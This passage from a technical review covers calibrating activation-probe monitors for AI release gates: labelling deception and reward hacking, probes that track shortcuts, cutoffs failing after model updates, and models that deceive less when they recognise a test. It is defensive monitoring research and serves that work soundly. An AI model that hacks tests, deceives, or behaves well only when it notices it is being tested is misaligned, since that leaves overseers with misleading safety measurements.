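Researchers also disagree about what counts as a hack. *hacktrace* (2026) uses two labels. The first applies whenever a model takes a shortcut. The second also requires the shortcut to work, meaning that the solution passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones. If an agent tampers with a test and the test still fails, a flag is correct under the first label and a false alarm under the second. The first label is usually better for a release gate, because even a failed attempt shows that the model sometimes tries to cheat.

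Cutoffs for these probes can also be set on data that differs from what the probes monitor. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) uses a probe cutoff that gives a 5% false alarm rate on the probe's validation data. The main version of that probe was trained on datasets from outside the environment it monitors, so its false alarm rate there may not be 5%.

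### How reliable are the labels?

A detection rate can't be more accurate than the labels used to calculate it, and deception is hard to label because it depends on what the model believes. Liars' Bench, a public test set for lie detectors, handles this by comparing a model's answers. In one part of the set, a reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). This works for simple facts but helps much less when a model may be lying about its own intentions, because there is no neutral question to which everyone knows the true answer.

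Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had GPT-4o label most of their responses as honest, deceptive or ambiguous, and left the ambiguous ones out of their main results. These made up 324 of the 1,329 insider trading reports and 84 of the 371 roleplaying responses. The researchers acknowledge that leaving out difficult cases may make the probes look better. They also dropped an entire test because they couldn't tell whether Llama was lying or confused. A release test will contain ambiguous responses too, and the gate will have to count each one as a violation or not.

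Cooney and colleagues found many likely errors in another part of Liars' Bench, where a model under pressure answers multiple-choice questions about dangerous science. Their checker, a language model, flagged 30% of the questions, mostly because the official answer seemed wrong. It also flagged 13% of the labels on Llama's honest answers and 34% of the labels on its lies. If all the flagged lies were actually honest answers, a perfect detector would appear to catch only 66% of lies.

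High agreement between human and automated labels doesn't rule out such problems. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of the scenario prompts in DeceptionBench lacked the facts needed to decide what was true, even though the benchmark's creators report 97.1% agreement with human judges. The paper also scored one set of responses for misalignment in general, using several versions of an automated judge. The share labelled misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on whether a score exactly at the cutoff counted. Labels can therefore depend on an arbitrary cutoff too, and a developer should set it before measuring the probe.

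*AgentDecept* avoids much of the difficulty by leaving intent out of its definition of deception. Its automated judge compares an agent's report with the record of what the agent had done and observed by then. The definition covers false claims of success but not honest reports of failure. The judge can still make mistakes, but a human reviewer can check its verdict against the record. Definitions like this are better for a release gate because the people who receive a flag can settle whether it is correct.

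### Is the probe detecting deception or something else?

Even with perfect labels, a probe may learn a shortcut by tracking some other feature that usually accompanies the behaviour. In one roleplaying response from Apollo's tests, an employee honestly admitted to exaggerating their role in a project. The probe scored this response above nearly all the everyday chat. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded that the probe partly tracked something like morality.

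A direct way to check a probe for false alarms is to write honest responses that look deceptive and count how many it flags. Gupta and colleagues tested two of Apollo's probes this way and found that they often raised false alarms. Possible triggers include the vocabulary of high-stakes situations, villainous characters and negative sentiment. This check suits a release gate well because it measures false alarms at the actual cutoff and needs no examples of real deception.

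Another check is to remove any difference between the prompts for true and false answers. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer factual questions, once as a normal assistant and once in a role such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The true answers followed one prompt and the false answers another, so a probe could distinguish them using only the prompt. The researchers then placed both answers after the same role prompt.

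They also built test sets in which a suspected shortcut favors the false answer. In one, the user asks for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction by using round brackets, while the false answer, "[11]", follows it. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Probe | Different prompts | Same prompt | True answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
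| Apollo, honest or dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Apollo, roleplaying | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| von Klinski and colleagues' own | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank true answers as more deceptive than false ones. Apollo's main probe and the Did-You-Lie probe scored below 0.5 on both harder tests, so no cutoff is likely to make them useful there. They seem to have learned to detect disobedience, which often accompanies lying because developers train models to be honest.

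von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe on examples in which the true answer breaks an instruction, so its perfect score on the bracket test is no surprise. Its result with matching prompts is more impressive. But passing tests for known shortcuts doesn't rule out others. On the newer model Gemma 4 31B, the Did-You-Lie probe did almost perfectly on all three of the researchers' shortcut tests and still had an AUROC of only 0.17 when the prompts matched.

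The results also depend on a debatable definition of lying, which counts an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as a normal assistant, even when the model is playing a part. Someone who thinks role-play isn't lying would count some of the probes' failures as correct. A developer has to decide whether such answers count as lies before choosing the harmless examples used to set the cutoff.

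Two more checks take little work. The developer can train a simple word-based classifier on the same labels. If it does as well as the probe, the probe may be detecting only the wording. The developer can also delete a suspicious phrase from the prompts and measure the AUROC again, then do the same with a random phrase of the same length for comparison. If only the first deletion causes a large drop, the probe depends on the suspicious phrase.

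The developer should also test the probe on a kind of deception that was absent from its training. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, for example, trains probes on lies told under instruction and scores them on three other parts of Liars' Bench. More varied training data may not be enough to make one probe general. When Cooney and colleagues trained the Apollo-style probe on more varied data, its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) instead argues for separate probes for particular kinds of deception. A gate that uses several probes has to divide its allowed false alarm rate among them, so each probe needs a stricter cutoff and more harmless data to certify that cutoff.

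## Does a cutoff still hold when the inputs or the model change?

A cutoff chosen for one model often gives very different error rates on the next. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probe cutoffs to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model. In 11 of 18 cases, the false alarm rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. The model is always new at a release gate, but the base rate and the mix of inputs can also change, and each of these changes requires its own correction.

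| What changes | What goes wrong | Repair | What the repair assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base rate of violations | Probabilities and precision, but not the error rates | Rescale the probabilities | Violations score as they did before, and so do harmless responses |
| The mix of inputs | The false alarm rate, and often the detection rate | Reweight the calibration data to match the new mix | The calibration data include every kind of input in the new mix |
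| The model | Possibly everything, including what the probe detects | Refit the probe and the cutoff on the new model | The labels are correct for the new model |

### When only the base rate changes

If violations become rarer but nothing else changes, the probe still flags the same shares of violations and harmless responses. A cutoff based on a false alarm budget therefore still works, but one based on the cost formula doesn't, because a given score now corresponds to a lower probability of a violation.

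Elkan's correction fixes the probabilities if the developer knows the new base rate. Saerens and colleagues, whom Shire and Kim cite, estimate it from unlabelled responses:

1. Start with the base rate in the training data.
2. Adjust every response's probability to the current base rate.
3. Take the average of the adjusted probabilities as the new base rate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

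Suppose a probe is trained on equal numbers of violations and harmless responses. It scores 90% of violations at 0.9 and the rest at 0.1, and it scores 90% of harmless responses at 0.1 and the rest at 0.9. In a new run of 1,000 responses, 180 score 0.9 and 820 score 0.1. The average score, 24.4%, is the first estimate of the violation rate. Adjusting the scores to that rate and averaging them again gives 16.2%. Repeating this step gives 13.2%, then 11.7%, and the estimate eventually settles at 10%. At that base rate, a response with an original score of 0.9 has only a 50% chance of being a violation.

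Lipton and colleagues' method estimates the violation rate from the share of responses flagged and the probe's error rates. For a yes-or-no question, it is the same calculation as the Rogan–Gladen correction. If the probe flags 18% of all responses, 90% of violations and 10% of harmless responses, the estimated violation rate is (18% − 10%) / (90% − 10%) = 10%. The method is therefore just as unreliable when violations are rare. Both methods also fail if harmless responses start to score higher, because they would count the extra flags as violations.

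### When the mix of inputs changes

Some harmless inputs score higher than others, so a different mix of them can change the false alarm rate even if the model and the probe stay the same. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested this on detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They set each cutoff to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On harmless prompts from real users, a linear probe with that cutoff flagged 12% to 26%, depending on the model and the source of the prompts.

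The small calibration set doesn't explain most of this, since chance alone would rarely push the rate above about 9%. A likelier cause is that the probe was also trained on Dolly prompts, so other Dolly prompts scored unusually low and made the cutoff too low for real users. A developer should therefore avoid choosing a cutoff on data that resemble the harmless training examples more closely than the release test data do.

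Bista and colleagues found a smaller effect with email. They set their BERT classifier's cutoff to flag 1% of legitimate messages from one collection, but it flagged 2.1% of those from another. Claude's rate stayed below 1% whichever collection they used for calibration. Three of Gao's monitors exceeded the 10% budget, which may be another example.

Cutoffs can still work when the inputs change. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) moved cutoffs for detecting factual errors from one dataset to another. For methods that score individual claims, this lowered the study's performance measure by at most 0.028. Moving a cutoff between scoring methods was much riskier, lowering the measure by up to 0.403 for methods that score whole sentences. Moving a probe to a new model is more like changing the scoring method than changing the dataset, so the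 old cutoff may not hold.

### How much can false alarms rise?

Bista and colleagues give an upper bound for conformal cutoffs:

false alarm rate ≤ α + ε

Here α is the limit used to set the cutoff, and ε is the total variation distance between the distributions of old and new harmless inputs. This is the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any one set of inputs.

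For example, suppose 10% of the harmless calibration tasks concern computer security and the rest concern writing, while 20% of the harmless tasks in the release test concern security. If the tasks within each subject are otherwise the same, ε is 10 percentage points. With a 1% limit, the bound is 11%, but the actual false-alarm rate in the test can't exceed 2%. That maximum occurs if the probe flags 10% of security tasks and no writing tasks, which gives a rate of exactly 1% on the calibration mix. If it flags 5.5% of security tasks and 0.5% of writing tasks, the rate rises from 1% to 1.5%. The rate could get close to 11% if the extra security tasks were replaced by a kind of task missing from the calibration data and the probe flagged all of them.

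The bound is hard to use because a developer rarely knows ε. Even a distance of one percentage point can double a 1% false alarm rate, and measuring a distance that small takes a lot of data.

If the developer knows how the mix has changed, importance weighting can correct for it. Bista and colleagues refer to a method by Tibshirani and colleagues that gives each calibration task a weight, equal to how many times more common that kind of task is in the test than in the calibration data. The conformal p-value becomes

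p = (weight of calibration tasks scoring at least as high + weight of the new task) / (weight of all calibration tasks + weight of the new task)

In the earlier example with nine harmless tasks, a new task with a score of 0.60 had a p-value of 0.2, because only one calibration task scored higher. Suppose the new task and that higher-scoring task are both about security and have a weight of 3 each, while the other eight tasks have a weight of 1 each. The p-value rises to (3 + 3) / (11 + 3), or 0.43. The new task looks less unusual because high-scoring security tasks are more common in the test.

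Weighting reduces the effective amount of data. If 100 of 1,000 calibration tasks concern security but half of the test tasks do, each security task needs a weight of 5 and each of the others a weight of 0.56. The usual formula for effective sample size, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), gives about 360 tasks. Weighting also can't correct for a kind of task that is missing from the calibration data.

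A stricter cutoff isn't a reliable alternative. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, a strict cutoff reduced detections for one of the models from 11 of 19 to one, yet it still raised many false alarms on new kinds of task.

### When a new cutoff isn't enough

New inputs can also change how a probe ranks hazardous inputs against safe ones, and changing the cutoff can't fix that. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) took safety probes trained on one benchmark and tested them on another, using models that take images as well as text. The AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.67. New cutoffs brought false alarms back to about 5%, but the probes then caught only 6% to 14% of hazards. Using the test labels to choose the best cutoff raised this to only 7% to 15%. Probes trained on the new benchmark caught 34% to 89%.

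*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested whether probes can tell harmful requests from legitimate work on the same subject. Schwarz trained probes for five language models on ordinary harmful and harmless requests, and set each cutoff to catch about 95% of the harmful ones. The main test used 70 pairs of requests with the same topic and similar wording, but only one request in each pair asked for something harmful.

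| | Ordinary requests | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.996 to 0.999 | 0.701 to 0.860 |
| Harmful requests detected | 94% to 98% | 94% to 100% |
| Harmless requests flagged | 0% to 1.2% | 69% to 99% |

The harmless requests in the middle column came from XSTest, a well-known set of difficult prompts that sound dangerous but aren't. The false alarm rate was low on these prompts but very high on the matched pairs. For one model, the probe flagged 69 of the 70 harmless requests in those pairs.

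The harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of pairs, so the probes detected some of the difference. But the topic affected the scores so much that no single cutoff worked well across pairs. When Schwarz chose new cutoffs on some of the matched pairs and tested them on the rest, the average of the miss rate and the false alarm rate was still 23% to 33%. Training new classifiers on matched pairs reduced that average to between 4% and 11% for the three models tested.

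The false alarm rates would have been lower if Schwarz had set the cutoffs with a false alarm budget, but the probes would have caught fewer harmful requests. Other kinds of probe trained on the same ordinary requests flagged at most 21% of the harmless matched requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. Language models wrote the pairs, so real requests may be easier or harder to separate. The results still strongly support training a probe on harmless examples that share the subject of the violations.

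### When the model changes

A probe's weights describe a direction in one model's activations. Further training can move the activations along that direction, which shifts all the scores, or it can change which direction carries the information. A probe can't be reused at all if the new model's activations have a different length, which is why Shire and Kim couldn't test reuse from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3.

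A shift in all the scores leaves the AUROC unchanged but can ruin the cutoff. If harmless scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the false alarm rate at a cutoff T is

false alarm rate = 1 − Φ((T − μ) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A 1% cutoff is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If the new model's harmless scores are one standard deviation higher, the false alarm rate is 9%. If their spread also grows by 20%, it is 13%.

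Shire and Kim found that changes in the mean and spread explained most of the change in false alarms in their experiments. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts in open-weight models with up to 9 billion parameters, then kept each probe and its 1% cutoff unchanged through 16 model updates. They also tested two of the updates on a second dataset, for a total of 18 cases. The table shows five of them.

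| Update | False alarm rate, relative to before | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base model to instruction-tuned | 17 times | 40% to 79% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base model to instruction-tuned | 6.8 times | 41% to 68% | 0.920 to 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 2.3 times | 77% to 84% | 0.981 to 0.981 |
| Tulu 3 8B, last step of training | 0.9 times | 83% to 81% | 0.987 to 0.987 |
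| Mistral 7B v0.1 to v0.2, instruction-tuned | 0.06 times | 74% to 37% | 0.978 to 0.973 |

The ratios are averages over many random splits of the data. In the worst case, the average false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC changed by at most 0.006 in all 18 cases, so a developer who checked only the AUROC would have missed every failure.

The last row is the most worrying for a release gate. After the update, the probe flagged far fewer prompts but missed most of the harmful ones. If a deception probe behaved this way, a developer comparing the old and new models' flag counts could mistake a shift in scores for an improvement in safety.

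Cutoffs held up much better across four later steps of post-training, where the false alarm rate stayed between 0.78 and 1.06 times its earlier value. This suggests reusing a cutoff is less risky between closely related versions of a model, but four cases are too few to rely on. Shire and Kim caution that they fed some models plain text and others formatted chats, so the type of update may not explain why some cutoffs failed and others held.

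### Should a developer reuse the probe or refit it?

Studies differ on how often a model update damages a probe's ranking of inputs. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, the direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts turned by 30 to 35 degrees when developers trained a model on another model's outputs, but the old probes' AUROC changed by no more than 0.011.

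*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports much more damage. Duan froze probes on two small models and counted how often an update reduced a probe's AUROC by at least 0.05. This happened in about 2% of cases after quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely, but in 43% to 54% after fine-tuning. The rate also ranged from 8% for probes that separate safe from unsafe requests to 57% for probes that detect personal information. Shire and Kim saw smaller AUROC losses in their fine-tuning experiments and could not explain the difference.

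A small loss in AUROC can come with a large drop in detection at a strict cutoff. For Duan's probes for high-stakes situations, the median AUROC loss was 0.014, but the median detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by about 12 percentage points.

Retraining the probes recovered most of the lost AUROC, so the models still contained the information. Duan also repaired probes without new labels, by running the same prompts through both models and fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones. This restored the ranking in all 111 cases that needed repair. But a developer who uses such a map still needs a new cutoff. When Shire and Kim tried two of these maps on nine of their cases, one left the false alarm rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine, and the other did so in six.

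Maps can even move a probe between unrelated models if the label depends only on the input. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) fitted rotations between six models using 600 unlabelled sentences. For harmful prompts, preferred replies and the difficulty of mathematics problems, the best transferred probes kept 94% to 99.5% of their advantage over chance. But for sycophancy, the AUROC of one type of probe fell from 0.82 to 0.62.

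The label for sycophancy depends on whether the model changes its own answer to match the user's opinion, and different models do so on different prompts. Deception labels also depend on the model, because the same false statement might be a lie from the old model and an honest mistake from the new one. A developer can reuse labelled harmful prompts to refit a probe, but a deception probe needs fresh labels for the new model's own responses.

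Running old transcripts through the new model avoids new labelling work, but the probe then trains on text that the model read and didn't write. Apollo's main deception probe was trained on such text and still caught the model's own blatant lies. Little direct evidence shows whether this works for subtler deception. Alpman and Altun recommend retraining on the new model whenever the original labelled data are available.

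### What if the model recognises the test?

Recalibration can't correct for evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested and may behave differently. Suppose a model deceives users in 5% of real tasks but only 0.5% of tasks it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of a developer's test tasks, it will deceive in about 0.95% of them (0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5%). Even a perfect probe would then understate the real rate by a factor of about five, because the model deceived less often during the test.

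Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked for this recognition in the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. They compared activations when the model's answer to a question such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?" was yes and when it was no. The resulting probe separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for a classifier that used only the length of the prompt. The researchers then applied it to four collections of deception tests:

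| Deception test | Prompts classified as tests |
|---|---|
| AI Liar | 37% |
| Roleplaying | 81% |
| Sandbagging | 94% |
| Insider trading | 100% |

These percentages suggest that many deception tests look artificial to the model, but they are weak evidence of how often it recognises a test. Nguyen and colleagues chose the cutoff on one dataset and used it unchanged on all the others, which can easily give the wrong rates. The probe also can't show whether the model acted on the information.

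The probe might also have detected formatting. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that prompts classified as tests often had more structure, and that real users' mathematics questions could look like tests. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) concluded that such probes in Llama 3.1 8B can respond to a benchmark's standard layout rather than to whether the model is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites work by Devbunova in which a probe found a real signal once its training data varied format and context separately. A developer training such a probe should therefore include real requests in benchmark format and test requests in ordinary chat format.

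A high awareness score is a reason to distrust a good test result, but it isn't a reason to fail the model. The developer can rerun more realistic versions of the flagged tasks, or compare the results with a simulation based on real conversations. If violations increase as the tasks become more realistic, the original test probably understated the problem.

### In what order should a developer recalibrate?

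After any change to a classifier, Bista and colleagues recommend freezing it, collecting fresh legitimate examples and recalculating the cutoff before using it again. A probe's scores depend on the model as well as the probe, so for a release gate the order is:

1. **Freeze the candidate.** This covers the weights, the numerical precision, the system prompt and the chat format. A change to any of them can change the activations.
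2. **Refit the probe.** The developer trains it on the candidate's activations, with labels that are correct for the candidate, and then fixes the layer and the aggregation rule.
3. **Collect fresh harmless data.** The candidate completes new tasks of the same kinds and lengths as those in the release test. People check that its responses are harmless, because it may misbehave on tasks that earlier models handled well. Certifying a 1% false alarm limit with 95% confidence takes at least 299 independent harmless tasks.
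4. **Set the cutoff** from the scores of those tasks.
5. **Test once.** The developer measures false alarms and detections on tasks that played no part in the earlier steps. With 300 harmless test tasks and a 1% limit, a sound cutoff would produce eight or more false alarms only about 1% of the time.

If the test fails, the developer should find the cause, correct it and test again on new tasks. The developer shouldn't adjust the cutoff to make it pass on the same data, because data used to choose a cutoff can't also be used to test whether it works.

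The raw cutoff will usually differ from one model to the next, but the release rule can stay the same. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026) describes a method that converts the raw scores of each new version of a security classifier into false alarm rates, using only harmless examples. A rule such as "alert at 1%" then gives every version the same false alarm rate, although the detection rate can still change.

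Late changes to the candidate model mean starting again from step 1, and safety training may be especially disruptive. When Shire and Kim fine-tuned a model for just 25 steps on safety data, false alarms at the worst layer reached 21 times their target. The same amount of training on general instructions raised them to at most 1.6 times the target. They tested only one model, with one training run per dataset, but developers often add safety training shortly before a release.

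A developer can quickly check whether an old cutoff has failed for a probe that detects harmful prompts by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and counting how many score above the cutoff. In Shire and Kim's tests, the check caught 94% of cases where the false alarm rate had at least doubled or halved, and wrongly flagged 11% of the others. Setting a new cutoff on the same prompts brought false alarms back to within about 2% of their target rate on average. In the worst case from the table, the new cutoff also reduced detection from 79% to 35%, slightly below the 40% before the model update.

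## What does anomaly detection offer when examples of the failure are scarce?

Anomaly detection needs no examples of the failure. A detector is trained on normal data and flags anything that differs enough from them, so a developer can set a cutoff using only harmless responses. Engineers use this approach to monitor servers, spacecraft and water treatment plants, where breakdowns are rare and the next one may be of a new kind. Developers face a similar problem when they worry about a behaviour that no model has yet shown.

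To build a release gate, a developer can use anomaly detection methods to set a trained probe's cutoff, or replace the probe with a detector that measures how unusual an activation is. In both cases, the developer can use harmless data to control false alarms but not misses.

### Extreme value theory

Counting alone can't set a very strict cutoff from a small sample. With 1,000 harmless tasks, for example, the smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/1,001, which rules out a limit of one false alarm in 10,000. Extreme value theory makes such a limit possible by assuming a shape for the tail of the distribution. *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory* (Siffer, Fouque and colleagues, 2017) uses the North Sea flood of 1953 as an example. After the flood, scientists had to work out how high to build a dike so that waves would almost never rise above it, allowing for waves higher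 than any on record.

The theory says that for most distributions, the amounts by which the highest values exceed a high level t follow roughly the same formula, the generalised Pareto distribution:

P(excess > x) ≈ (1 + γx/σ)^(−1/γ)

Here σ sets the scale of the excesses, and γ describes how quickly extreme values become rare. Very high scores remain fairly common if γ is positive, while the scores have an upper limit if it is negative.

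Siffer and colleagues' method, SPOT, starts with about 1,000 scores. It puts t at the 98th percentile, fits γ and σ to the scores above t, and calculates the cutoff z for a chosen false alarm rate q:

z = t + (σ/γ) × ((q × n / N)^(−γ) − 1)

where n is the number of scores and N is the number above t. Suppose 20 of 1,000 harmless tasks score above t = 2, and the fit gives σ = 0.5 and γ = 0.1. For a false alarm rate of 0.1%, q × n / N is 0.05, and the cutoff is 2 + 5 × (0.05^(−0.1) − 1) = 3.75.

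SPOT was designed for streaming data, and it refits the tail as new scores arrive. A release gate should use only the initial fit, because refitting would let the candidate model's scores move the cutoff during the test.

### The danger of extrapolating

Twenty scores are very few for estimating the shape of a tail. The standard error of γ in this example is about 0.25, so values of −0.2 and 0.4 are both plausible. The table shows the cutoff for each, with σ held at 0.5.

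| Target false alarm rate | γ = −0.2 | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.32 | 2.36 | 2.40 |
| 0.1% | 3.13 | 3.75 | 4.89 |
| 0.01% | 3.63 | 5.49 | 11.16 |

At 1%, about ten of the 1,000 scores lie above the cutoff, and the choice of γ hardly matters. At 0.01%, the cutoff lies beyond nearly all the data and depends mostly on γ. If the true γ were 0.4, a cutoff of 5.49 would flag about 0.07% of harmless tasks, seven times the target. (Holding σ fixed exaggerates the spread somewhat, because a fit with a higher γ usually has a lower σ.)

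The choice of t also matters. Setting it too high leaves too few scores to fit, while setting it too low brings in scores that don't belong to the tail. *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for robust modeling of heavy-tailed time series* (2021) describes this trade-off.

Siffer and colleagues tested SPOT on random values from a standard normal distribution, where the correct cutoff for flagging 0.1% of values is about 3.09. The average error in SPOT's cutoff was small and shrank as more data arrived. But a small error in the cutoff can cause a large error in the false alarm rate. A cutoff 5% too low would flag about 0.17% of values instead of 0.1%.

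In a test on recorded network traffic, SPOT caught 86% of attack traffic with a false alarm rate just under 4%, although q was one in 10,000. The limit q applied to 50-millisecond windows, but the false alarm rate counted connections, and Siffer and colleagues flagged every connection in a flagged window, including harmless ones.

A release gate faces a more serious problem when the sample is missing a whole kind of harmless task. Suppose one harmless task in 2,000 involves computer security and these tasks all score about 6. A sample of 1,000 has a 61% chance of containing none of them. The fitted tail would then reflect only the other tasks, and a cutoff of 5.49 would flag every security task, making the false alarm rate at least five times the target. SPOT also assumes that scores are independent and come from a distribution that doesn't change, and test tasks often violate both assumptions.

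An extreme value cutoff is therefore an estimate, whereas the order-statistic method gives a guarantee if its assumptions hold. The extreme value cutoff is useful for planning, or for a gate where people read every flag. If the release rule counts flags that no one has read, the developer should collect the 2,995 harmless tasks needed to certify a 0.1% limit.

### Forecasting failures that haven't happened yet

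Extreme value theory can also estimate how bad the worst prompt will be after release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, started from the fact that a prompt which fails to produce a harmful response once may succeed on the thousandth try. They estimated this probability, p, for each test prompt and converted it to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Their method fits a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating ψ to the logarithm of the number of prompts, and extends it to larger numbers of prompts. Suppose the highest expected score is −2 among 100 prompts (a 0.06% chance of a harmful response) and −1.5 among 1,000 (1.1%). Each tenfold increase in prompts adds 0.5 to the highest score, so among 100,000 prompts it should be −0.5 (19%).

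The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, compared with 72% across all the settings they tried. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been wrong by far more. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is the dangerous direction for a release decision.

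These results justify holding back a model when the forecast is bad, but they are not strong enough to clear a model when the forecast is good. The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same source as the prompts the model receives after release. Most experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which is only a proxy for useful instructions.

### Cumulative sums

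Some failures never produce a single extreme score. An agent that gradually drifts from its instructions may look only slightly suspicious at each step. In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page proposed a test for this kind of change in factory production, now called CUSUM, for "cumulative sum". It adds up small excesses and raises an alarm when the total is too high:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k), starting from S₀ = 0

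Here xₜ is the score at step t, rescaled so that harmless steps have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The allowance k is the amount by which a score must exceed the harmless average before it adds to the total. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a level h. With k = 0.5 and h = 3, an invented sequence of nine steps gives:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
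| Score x | 0.2 | −0.4 | 2.0 | −0.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Total S | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.5 |

The isolated spike at step 3 has almost no lasting effect, but the run of moderate scores from step 5 triggers an alarm at step 9. A cutoff on single scores would have to be below 1.4 to catch any part of that run, and would then also flag the spike.

Factories run continuously, so their engineers choose h by the average time between false alarms. For independent, normally distributed scores and k = 0.5, a standard approximation gives:

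| Alarm level h | Average steps between false alarms | Average steps to detect a rise of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120 | 6 |
| 4 | 340 | 8 |
| 5 | 940 | 10 |
| 7.4 | about 10,000 | 15 |

Raising h makes false alarms rarer very quickly and delays detection only slightly. Because each task in a release test ends, the right target is the chance of a false alarm per task, not the average time between false alarms. With h = 5, a harmless task of 100 steps has roughly a 10% chance of a false alarm. Reducing that to 1% requires an h of about 7.4. A simpler method is to run CUSUM on complete harmless tasks, use the highest total in each as the task's score, and set h from those scores as for any other aggregation rule. This also avoids assuming that the steps within a task are independent.

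### Window length, accuracy and delay

CUSUM doesn't always beat a simpler rule. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) used it to detect drops in a small language model's confidence as the model solved math problems. The aim was to stop bad solutions early and take a majority vote among the rest. On the harder of two benchmarks, with half the usual number of tokens, the best detector gave 88.4% accuracy, while generating fewer solutions gave 90.0%. CUSUM did no better than a cutoff on a moving average.

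Mallappa also examined a popular score, the lowest average confidence in any window of 2,048 tokens, which takes the minimum of rolling means instead of the maximum. On the harder benchmark, it separated correct from incorrect solutions with an AUROC of 0.585. An exponential average with a memory of about 256 tokens raised that to 0.684, but ranking solutions from shortest to longest reached 0.715. On the easier benchmark, no other window or filter beat the original score. After Mallappa removed the effect of length, the original score was no better than chance on either benchmark.

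Confidence drifts slowly, so a longer solution has more chances to drift low. As the portion examined grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, the lowest window average fell by 0.74. It fell by only 0.15 when Mallappa shuffled the tokens, which removes slow drift. The study covers one small model and no misbehaviour, but a probe's scores may drift in the same way. A developer should check whether task length alone separates violations from harmless tasks as well as the probe does.

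Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) compare accuracy and delay more clearly in a robotics study, *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*. They set cutoffs using only successful runs, 50 for each simulated task and ten for each real one. Summing a score over the whole run could increase accuracy but raised alarms late, mostly because failed runs last longer and accumulate higher totals. Using only the current step raised alarms slightly earlier but flagged most of the successful runs. A sliding window over recent steps was the best compromise.

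An anomaly detector on a robot has to give a warning early enough for someone to stop the robot. At a release gate, the run has usually finished before anyone examines the scores, so the developer can use the whole transcript and trade speed for accuracy. The developer still has to keep the total score from mainly reflecting the length of the task.

### How benchmarks made weak detectors look strong

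Anomaly detection also offers a warning about evaluation. For years, researchers tested time-series detectors using a rule called point adjustment. If a detector flags any moment within an anomaly, the rule counts every moment of that anomaly as detected. Researchers justified this by arguing that one alert is enough for an operator to act.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, showed that random scores can look excellent under this rule. Suppose a recording of 10,000 time steps contains one 500-step anomaly, and a detector flags 1% of steps at random. It flags about five steps of the anomaly and 95 normal steps, for an F1 of 0.02. But it has a 99% chance of flagging the anomaly at least once, and point adjustment then credits it with detecting all 500 steps. Precision rises to 84%, the detection rate to 100% and F1 to 0.91.

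The adjustment also raises the scores of real detectors, increasing F1 from 0.32 to 0.85 in one example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022). Kim and colleagues also found that, without the adjustment, an untrained neural network did about as well as published methods. They proposed giving credit for a whole anomaly only if the detector flags more than K% of it.

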